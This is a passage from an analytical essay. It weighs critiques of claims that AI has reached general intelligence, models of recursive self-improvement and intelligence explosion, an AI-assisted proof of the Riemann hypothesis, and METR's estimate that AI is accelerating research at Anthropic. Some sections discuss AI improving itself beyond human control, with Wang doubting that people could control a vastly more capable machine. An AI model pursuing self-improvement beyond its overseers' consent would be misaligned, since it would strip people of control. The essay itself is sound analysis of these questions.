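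In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) uses Searle's distinction to reject the whole inference. He finds the definition in the *Nature* article circular, because "cognitive tasks" seems to mean tasks that require intelligence. He also finds it too broad, because a list of what intelligent beings can do doesn't distinguish intelligence from a good simulation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal doesn't help a miner rule out pyrite, which is also yellow. Feser takes intelligence to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics and language follows from this capacity.

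He compares AI developers to stage magicians. However amazing the trick is, we know it isn't magic because the methods are ordinary. He argues that computers work only on the physical form of symbols, so better training can only produce a more convincing simulation.

The comparison with magic assumes what it needs to show. Magic is by definition something ordinary methods can't produce, but whether they can produce intelligence is the question in dispute. Simulating a storm produces no rain, but simulating addition produces a real sum, and a proof from a machine that supposedly only simulates reasoning is still a proof if every step is valid. Feser's objection to the definition is stronger, because the definition does leave open whether intelligence consists in what a system can do or in how it does it.

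That choice divides the two sides. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do. Chen and colleagues accept this, calling intelligence "a functional property" that different materials can support. Functionalists then have only questions of evidence left to settle, whereas Feser thinks no amount of evidence about behaviour would be enough to show intelligence. One of his readers asks whether there is anything a computer could never do because it lacks intelligence. If there isn't, the dispute doesn't affect which jobs machines can do, though it may still matter for whether we owe them anything.

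A contributor to Leiter Reports instead questions what "it" refers to when we ask whether it is intelligent. The contributor sees no natural line between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between one person's chat and another's, only electrical activity that companies have divided into products. Another reader replies that language models exist now and didn't in 1926. A developer can also identify a model exactly by its stored values.

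### Whether many tests support one conclusion

Chen and colleagues rely on what they call a cascade of evidence, in which no single test is decisive but the results accumulate. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, object that the tests don't all measure the same property. A conversation, an olympiad problem and a piece of creative writing may each require a different ability, so adding up the results doesn't show how much of any one ability the system has.

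This would be a serious problem if the conclusion were about a single hidden capacity, but it is less serious if general intelligence is a collection of abilities. People accept a decathlon total as a measure of all-round athletic ability even though the ten events need different strengths. The events do have to be fair, and they have to cover what "all-round athlete" means, which ten throwing events would not. The evidence in the expert tier has a similar gap, because most of it comes from problems that someone has already stated clearly.

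Subasioglu and Subasioglu make another argument, which they consider stronger, that a test score reflects both a system's capacity and what it has already seen. An adult who has never studied Roman law isn't unintelligent for failing an exam in it, and a model that passes may only have seen leaked answers. The authors think no performance test can separate capacity from exposure, though new tasks reduce the problem. The paper's example is ARC-AGI-2, on which models that had mastered the previous version scored a few per cent. By late 2026 even Inkling 2 Small did well on it, so it is no longer evidence of a lasting limit.

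They would prefer to examine how a system is organised, for instance whether it can revise its knowledge without retraining. That could add useful evidence, since it would help to distinguish working out an answer from remembering it. But their definition deliberately describes a humanlike organisation, and they acknowledge that a system could reach human level by quite different means, so a machine could fail their definition and still satisfy the one in the *Nature* article.

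### An argument that AGI is impossible

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further than the other critics and claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence. Their argument is mathematical and does not appeal to a soul or anything else non-physical.

Their central idea is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example in which a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. If four people start with $100 each and get the four possible results of two rounds, they end with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to about $110, but three of the four have lost money, and over many rounds almost everyone loses nearly all their money. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge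 a particular player's prospects.

Machine learning assumes that future cases will resemble the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations that past data don't represent. Low error in training and testing therefore doesn't guarantee later success. They conclude that computers can only run mathematical models and that an adequate model of human intelligence can't be obtained.

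The lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible. People also learn from a limited past and face new situations without a guarantee, and they mostly cope. Landgrebe and Smith regard this ability as the essence of intelligence, and as materialists, they accept that at least one physical system has it. Evolution produced that system without a mathematical model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that training, which also proceeds without such a model, can never produce anything similar.

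Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training, if testers keep it private and renew it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games partly test this prediction, and Astra solved nearly all of them with its usual memory. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that a game with fixed rules is much more predictable than ordinary life.

They review the faults in SWE-bench Verified and other tests, but concede that these faults don't prove their thesis. A broken thermometer can't show whether a patient has a fever. Similarly, flawed benchmarks weaken the case that AGI is here without showing that it can't be.

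### Reliability and real work

The remaining objections concern things that testers can measure. One is that language models make things up, or "hallucinate". Chen and colleagues answer that humans also have false memories and biases, and often state them with confidence. The philosopher Elisa Freschi replies on Daily Nous that the machines' mistakes are of a different kind. Another contributor says this matters because a professor can usually tell you which of her answers are shaky, whereas a model's errors are hard to predict.

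Suppose two bookkeepers each make two mistakes in 100 entries. The first marks five entries as doubtful, including both mistakes, and the second marks none. A supervisor has to check five entries from the first bookkeeper and all 100 from the second. Only the first can work with little supervision, even though their error rates are equal.

Small error rates also add up over long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent. A system that gets 99% of steps right will complete about 37% of such tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right will complete about 90%. A model can therefore do very well on exam questions and badly on a week's work, unless it corrects its own mistakes.

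Results on realistic work are much lower than exam scores. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that the leading agents completed about one in four tasks on a University of California, Berkeley benchmark built from the actual assignments of working professionals. Astra probably does better, but its September results on office tasks were still far from dependable.

How much this counts against Chen and colleagues depends on the comparison. An accountant given the work of architects, lawyers and chemists would probably fail most of it too, so completing one in four assignments across many professions might be respectable by the standard of an individual human. It would be a clear failure by the standard in OpenAI's charter, where the comparison is with the people who normally do each job.

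Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) describes a test of judgement over a longer period. In April the start-up General Reasoning gave eight leading systems detailed statistics and had them bet through a simulated season of English football. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money. Most people who bet on football also lose money, so the result would show that the models have worse judgement than ordinary people only if ordinary people with the same statistics and rules had done better.

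Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and reports that only a minority of firms earn meaningful returns from it. This evidence is indirect at best, because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and a capable system could have little economic effect at first. The estimate also dates from 2025, so it is of little use for judging later systems.

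### Uneven ability, learning and bodies

Uneven ability is a problem for the argument, which requires depth across many fields. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that machines will combine superhuman skill in some areas with surprising errors in others, and even within the same area. In February, a contributor to Leiter Reports reported that models asked for a labelled drawing of a possum would draw the animal well but point the label "ear" at a foot. Another contributor blamed the way developers attach vision to a language model and expected the fault to disappear within one to three years. Single failures like this soon become outdated as evidence, so critics who rely on them have to keep finding new ones.

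Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, gives a subtler example. He says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to the models learning from written judgments, which leave out much of what influences a judge. This is a real gap in the models' knowledge, but law students have general intelligence, so it is stronger evidence against the claim that models match experts than against the *Nature* argument.

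Objections about learning are harder to answer. Critics complain that a model needs vastly more text than a child does to learn a language. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This answers the complaint about how the model got its abilities, but not a complaint about whether it can keep learning, as the slower chess master still can after a defeat.

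Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence that models learned from playing the same game repeatedly. Astra, released two months later, learns well within a single ARC-AGI-3 game, but Forrester's analysts say it keeps what it learns for only one session.

David Duffy, another contributor to Daily Nous, compares models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that can leave people unable to form lasting new memories. He thinks such patients are still generally intelligent, and most people would agree. But many cognitive tasks take weeks of accumulated experience, so these patients can't do them. The comparison therefore counts against Chen and colleagues on the definition they start from, which is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks people can, though it supports them if general intelligence means the kind of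 mind a person has.

The objection that AI has no body is weaker, at least in its usual form. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* holds that touch, movement and shared attention in infancy are the basis for later abstract thinking. People may acquire concepts that way, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could produce them. Chen and colleagues point out that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't diminish his intelligence.

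The Hawking example proves less than Chen and colleagues suggest. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals, and that a body matters because it provides constant feedback from one's surroundings. An agent that runs programs and reads the results gets some such feedback. Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, finds an inconsistency in the article, which defines general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, then dismisses tasks involving movement as a human-centred bias. Chen and colleagues could fix this by limiting the claim to tasks that don't need a body, which would make it narrower but clearer.

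They treat autonomy in much the same way. They admit that models don't form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which people would call intelligent even though it spoke only when asked a question. The comparison works for intelligence in general but less well for "almost all cognitive tasks", because noticing what needs doing is a large part of many jobs.

### A sceptic's ten tasks

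Gary Marcus has been more specific than many critics about what would change his mind. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the two men agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI systems can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

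A panel of judges will decide the bet. Developers can't use ten completely separate systems for the ten tasks, but they may adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks. They thought ordinary adults could do four of the ten tasks, experts could do another two, and only the most proficient people could do the other four. The list appears to follow that order. The last column is a provisional reading of the evidence. "Open" means that good results on related work don't settle whether a system meets the wording of the bet.

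| Task | Level | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists, and summarise it accurately | Ordinary adult | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel's plot and characters reliably | Ordinary adult | Open |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Probably, for simple games |
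| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Open |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Open |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no help | Most proficient | No, according to Marcus |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no help | Most proficient | Open |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no help | Most proficient | Open |
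| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Most proficient | Partly |

The video-game task has the best evidence, because of Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3. Commercial video games are faster and more complicated, so the judges could still ask for more evidence. For the proof task, OpenAI says Astra translated its proposed Navier–Stokes proof into a formal language and checked it, but the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The same proposed proof is also relevant to the discovery task, but solving a famous problem isn't necessarily the "paradigm-shifting" discovery that the bet describes.

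Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, returned to the list on 2 September, the day before Astra's launch. He wrote that machines still struggle to avoid making up facts, which smart people can do, and to produce novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, which the very best writers can do. Made-up facts matter to the bet because the film, biography, legal and programming tasks all forbid inventions or bugs. A system that did everything else but still made such errors regularly would complete six of the ten tasks and lose.

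Eight successes would also have to include at least two of the four hardest tasks. Hardly any human could manage that, so the list is far too demanding as a minimum for general intelligence, and Chen and colleagues would be right to reject it as one. But Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence, so Marcus, a well-known sceptic, has already said how he would interpret that result. If the best system gets six or seven, Brundage will lose the bet, but whether that system has general intelligence will still depend on which tasks it failed.

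## How claims of runaway progress differ from capability milestones

The judges of Marcus and Brundage's bet will look at what AI systems can do by the end of 2027. They won't need to know how fast the systems were improving, because eight successes would count even if progress had stopped months earlier. A claim that an intelligence explosion is happening is about the cause of progress as well as its speed, so it needs both measurements over time and a reason to think that AI systems themselves, rather than bigger budgets, are causing the acceleration.

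### Good, Vinge and Chalmers

Good's 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes his definition of it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

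Good's argument starts from a machine that is already superintelligent, so it doesn't show that a machine of ordinary human ability would start runaway progress. It also leaves out how long each new design takes. Suppose the machine takes a year to design its successor, the successor takes two years to design the next one, and that one takes four. Every machine is better than the last, yet progress is slowing down. The argument needs a further premise, that better designers speed up the work by more than its growing difficulty slows it down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, later treated this as a question about reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

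Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, is mainly about prediction. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from computers, large networks, links between people and machines, or improvements to the human brain. After that, he thought, minds greater than ours would drive events, and our models of the future would stop working. He could still estimate when this would happen, because that doesn't require knowing what would follow.

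The philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
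3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Here, "before long" can mean within centuries and "soon after" can mean within decades, so a person could accept all of these claims and still think Musk's welcome to the singularity came far too early.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but they can't adjust the method to produce something far more intelligent. Chalmers therefore assumes that developers will use a method they can extend, which seems reasonable for a training program they can change and rerun.

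Whether machines reach AI++ depends on how much each one can improve on the last. If each machine can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the fiftieth successor will be about 117 times as intelligent as the original, assuming intelligence can be measured on such a scale. If the gain instead halves at each step, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no successor will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original.

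Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every premise. Intelligence might have a ceiling not far above the human level, or returns might diminish as in the example. Skill at designing AI might not bring other abilities with it. A war or a shortage of resources could interrupt the process. People, or the machines themselves, might also decide not to continue. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

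### Three meanings of "singularity"

People now use "singularity" for self-accelerating progress, for a future that nobody can predict, and for superintelligence. These often appear together in stories about the future, but any of them could occur alone. Superintelligence could arrive after forty years of steady progress, in the year most experts had expected. Self-accelerating progress could be predictable for a while, as the early spread of an epidemic is. And a political crisis can make next year unpredictable even without advances in AI.

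Altman's statements show how easily a speaker can move between these meanings. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* says, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing can return from beyond a black hole's event horizon, so this is a claim that a process has begun and won't reverse. But he also forecast systems that could produce novel insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. He was therefore not describing Vinge's singularity, beyond which the future can't be predicted. His September 2026 phrase "continuous ramp of superintelligence" refers instead to the level of ability.

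He has also predicted that AGI could come within five years and pass with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says we're in the "intelligence big bang"*. That would be a capability milestone without a singularity in any sense.

### Kinds of recursive self-improvement

In the same essay, Altman called the use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The speedup depends on how much of the work the AI does. Suppose programming takes 40% of a research team's time, and an AI assistant makes it instantaneous. The team now finishes projects in 60% of the time, or about 1.7 times as fast. That is a large gain, but a better programming assistant can't add to it, because no programming time is left to save.

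A system that also chooses experiments and interprets their results can affect more of the schedule. If it does all of this well enough to produce its own successor, the process could continue without people. Many arrangements fall between the assistant and this closed loop, with AI doing most of the work, measured in hours, while people decide what is worth trying. A company in that position might truthfully report that AI does 90% of its research, and still slow down drastically if its ten best researchers resigned.

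The loops also differ in what they improve. A better training method can go into use within weeks, while a better chip takes years to design and manufacture, and a new factory takes even longer. An intelligence explosion that relied on software alone could therefore start sooner, but it would be limited to existing chips. One that also improved chips and factories could go further, and people would probably have more time to notice it.

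### A simple model of growth

A simple model treats ability as a single number, A, and makes the speed of progress depend on it:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate at which ability grows. The constant k is that rate when A is 1. The exponent p says how strongly present ability affects further progress, after allowing for the fact that researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If p is 0, more ability doesn't help, and progress continues at the same rate. If A is 1 at the start, the solution for any p except 1 is:

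A(t) = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p))

When p is 1, ability grows exponentially, as e^(kt). When p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. When p is above 1, the formula reaches infinity at the finite time 1 ÷ ((p − 1)k). The table uses k = 0.5 a year.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |
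| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | Infinite |

When p is 1.5, ability quadruples in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, then in three months. Each period is half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into four years.

All three columns describe recursive self-improvement, since more ability brings faster progress in each. Even with p at 0.5, the yearly gain rises from 0.56 to 0.69 to 0.81, so a company on that path could correctly say that its progress was accelerating. But its percentage growth would be falling, from 56% in the first year to 36% in the third. Anyone who claims acceleration should therefore say whether they mean larger yearly gains or a rising growth rate.

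The three paths are hard to tell apart early on. After a year, the highest figure is only 14% above the lowest, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. The observer also doesn't know k in advance. If k is two-thirds instead of 0.5, the path with p at 0.5 reaches 1.78 after one year, the same as the path that later diverges. After two years, they are at 2.78 and 4. The useful sign is a yearly multiple that keeps rising, as in 1.78, 2.25 and 4, but it takes three years to observe those multiples, which leaves only one year before the path diverges. Altman joked about the problem in January 2025 with a six-word story that placed him near the singularity, "unclear which side".

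The choice of scale can also mislead. A benchmark that ends at 100% will show progress slowing near the top, however fast the systems are improving. And k isn't constant, because companies keep adding researchers and computers. If a company doubles its spending, progress may speed up even when AI contributes nothing to the research, so a faster pace is not enough to show that AI is speeding up its own development.

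No real quantity becomes infinite. Computers need electricity, experiments take time, and a training run can't use chips that nobody has made yet. The formula must therefore fail before year four, but perhaps only shortly before. Multiplying the right side by (1 − A/1,000) caps ability at 1,000 times the starting level. With p at 1.5, the cap makes almost no difference in the first year, and ability still reaches 500 times the starting level just before year four. Physical limits rule out infinite ability, but ruling out an intelligence explosion would require showing that those limits are close to the starting level.

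### Why neither claim implies the other

AGI could arrive under a demanding definition and barely change the pace of progress. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers builds a machine that matches a well-educated adult at every mental task and costs as much per hour as a human employee, then adds 1,000 copies of it. Most well-educated adults can't do advanced AI research, so the copies mainly take over administration and routine programming, and the researchers work somewhat faster. The next large improvement needs a new generation of chips, which takes four years. Similarly, humans have long been generally intelligent, and there are billions of them, but they haven't redesigned their own brains.

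A claim of runaway progress could be true while a claim of AGI is still false. Suppose a laboratory has a system that designs training methods but can't discuss a film or read a contract. It proposes a change, tries it on a small model, keeps it if it works, and repeats this millions of times. Its first major improvement takes a year, its improved successor needs six months for the next, and the one after that needs three. AI progress would then be accelerating itself without any machine having general ability, though this might not last, since someone could use the new methods to train a general system.

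Getting from human-level machines to runaway progress takes at least four further premises:

1. The machines can do the work of AI researchers, and not only that of typical adults.
2. Developers can run enough copies to add substantially to what human researchers already do.
3. Each improvement speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down, so that p is above 1.
4. Experiments, chips, electricity and people's consent don't hold the process back for long.

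The reverse inference holds only if the improvements carry over to abilities outside AI research and the process continues long enough for that to happen. Most disagreement about whether AGI would quickly lead to a singularity is about premises 3 and 4, which no test of a single model can settle.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Both kinds of claim came up together in November 2026, over a proof in pure mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, whose only divisors are 1 and themselves. There are 78,498 primes below a million, while a method that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. If the hypothesis is true, the error in such estimates never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. Bernhard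 Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 as a statement about where a certain function equals zero.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof-checking language. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public the day before, so it had an interest in good news. That interest matters much less than it did for Huang's post about AGI, because anybody with enough computing power could check the proof.

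Dozens of people did so within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result after four checks. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. The code compiled without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in Mathlib exactly, to guard against a proof of something slightly different. Several separate checking programs also accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general hypothesis, but the communities' certificate covers only the classical one.

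The proof is almost certainly correct, but people don't yet understand it. Alpöge admitted that he had released the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that, for now, nobody even knows why the theorem is true. Datta reports that one team has compressed the code to some 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length, which should make the proof easier to understand. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize when The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* appeared in early December. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute called the announcement historic but said its evaluation depends on broad acceptance through understanding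 as well as correctness.

### What the proof shows about ability

The proof is very strong evidence against the claim that only humans can contribute the central ideas to a great mathematical discovery. It is weaker evidence about what Claude can do alone. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes at length a note in which Alpöge says he was steering the work towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. He found the right place to try this, and Claude then "far outpaced" him, with dozens of advances that left him in awe. In a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the two to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. To find out how much Alpöge's guidance mattered, somebody could give the same model other famous problems with no guidance,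 or with guidance from a less able mathematician.

Musk went much further. According to El Cronista, he had already called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before he welcomed everyone to the singularity. In the post itself he called the superintelligence "unequivocal", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*, but he didn't name the system he meant or give any other evidence. His companies compete with Anthropic, so his praise for Claude is more believable than praise for his own model would have been. But he had also announced an "intelligence Big Bang" in July 2025, when he launched a model of his own, and this announcement is less informative because he makes them so readily.

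Superintelligence has to cover nearly all cognitive work, and the proof is one result in one field. Mathematicians had failed to find it for 167 years, so it does suggest superhuman ability in that field, at least when the system has a good guide. The proof doesn't show whether the same system could also run a company or write a great novel, and outsiders couldn't investigate that because Alpöge had used an internal version of Claude.

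### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and former chief AI scientist at Meta, answered Musk the same day. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) gives his post in full. He pointed out that there was still no "level-5" autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a person could. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, he wrote, while Musk's companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that robots couldn't come close to what an eight-year-old does without training, and called all this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

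One user objected that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. That weakens the comparison of learning speeds, but it doesn't show that any car can drive itself everywhere. Another user said that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying customers. He and LeCun could both be right, because such a service can be safer than human drivers on the roads where it operates and still fall short of level 5.

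LeCun's examples are good evidence against superintelligence if its definition includes perceiving and acting in the physical world. Someone who limits "cognitive work" to what a person can do at a desk can set them aside, but should state that limit when announcing that superintelligence has arrived. *Musk bị phản bác*, by Bảo Lâm, reports that LeCun had already used the example of the 17-year-old in March 2024, just after Musk predicted that AI might be smarter than any individual human within a year. LeCun can fairly say that his standard hasn't changed since then. But enormous progress in mathematics and programming has brought AI hardly any closer to meeting that standard, so it is a poor guide to how fast those abilities are improving.

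LeCun's examples don't show whether AI progress has become self-accelerating, because a system doesn't need to be able to drive to design a better training method. His reply therefore challenges Musk's claim about superintelligence, but leaves open whether Musk's claim about the singularity is true in Good's sense.

### From mathematics to AI research

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, tried to connect the two claims. In an essay posted the same day as Musk's remark, he argued that proving the Riemann hypothesis takes more intelligence than almost any other human work, including AI research. He concluded that models that can help prove it will be able to automate AI research and become "clearly superhuman at improving themselves", as Hindustan Times quotes him. He thinks that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" in other fields, and that models needed only specialised knowledge,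 context and practical skills. But he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a machine 1,000 times as capable as they are, and urges the industry to change course.

His argument assumes that tasks lie on one scale of difficulty, so that a machine that manages a harder task can manage every easier one. LeCun's examples undermine this assumption more than they undermine anything in Musk's post, because almost everyone finds driving easier than number theory. AI research is closer to mathematics than driving is, but its results can take longer to check. A model can use Lean to check whether a proof is valid without anyone running an experiment, whereas testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips.

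Yudkowsky's version is more careful. Mowshowitz quotes his view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Some AI research can be tested this way, such as whether a program trains a given model faster. Other parts are harder to test, such as which abilities to aim for or whether a model will behave safely after release. The proof therefore gives some support to the premise that machines can do AI researchers' work, but almost none to the premises about diminishing returns, chips and consent.

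Yudkowsky also answers a common suspicion that AI developers try many famous mathematical problems and announce only the few that happen to suit machines. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long before the proof, so nobody could have chosen it afterwards. This makes the proof better evidence of mathematical ability than an equally difficult result that no one had named beforehand.

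### What the failed forecasts show

The proof also surprised forecasters, which is relevant to Vinge's meaning of the singularity. The estimated date for a solution on Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz cautions that many participants don't update their predictions regularly, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. When someone asked Claude itself for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

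In August, Anthropic asked an internal Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model instead improved a related result, raising a known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. It may technically have been right, because Alpöge's timeline starts with a different result, which OpenAI announced on 6 October. OpenAI also claimed that day to have proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime, and he called the November result "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

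After the proof, forecasts swung the other way. Within about a week, the price on a real-money prediction market implied that the chance of an answer to P versus NP before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP, another of the Clay Institute's problems, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but that the market overreacted. Such a large change in informed people's estimates within a week is a good reason not to put much trust in forecasts about the next famous theorem.

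That loss of foresight is real but limited to one field. Altman's forecast that systems capable of novel insights would arrive in 2026 looks good in hindsight. Progress in driving has been slower than people expected. Musk had repeatedly promised fully self-driving Teslas, but when Bảo Lâm wrote in 2024, none of the cars could fully drive themselves. Forecasters can also miss a sudden advance when progress isn't accelerating, for example when one new idea makes an old problem solvable. Telling such an advance apart from self-acceleration requires measuring how much of the work of improving AI the systems now do, and whether improvements are coming faster as a result.

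## Evidence on whether AI progress is accelerating itself

A company claiming that its AI progress is accelerating itself would need to show that its models are improving faster than before, that AI systems rather than extra chips or staff are the cause, and that each gain in speed leads to another. An AI assistant that doubles everyone's productivity may not meet the last requirement, because it could double the pace of progress once without raising it again.

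The table gives yearly progress on three invented paths. The pace is 1 unit a year until 2025 and then doubles.

| Year | Doubles once | Keeps doubling | Doubles, then falls back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2027 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2028 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Only the middle path is an intelligence explosion, but all three are identical until the end of 2026. Researchers who measured the pace in 2026 could find that it had doubled, and perhaps learn why, but they would need other evidence to predict which path progress would follow.

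### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside attempt to measure the pace of AI progress within a company comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Its staff studied internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that, on well-specified tasks, the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is less sure about broader tasks.

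According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working on the estimate. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

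The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, so it can be used to compare models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this scale before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
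| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the method is wrong. The range below it comes from varying the method, and at its lower end there is hardly any acceleration.

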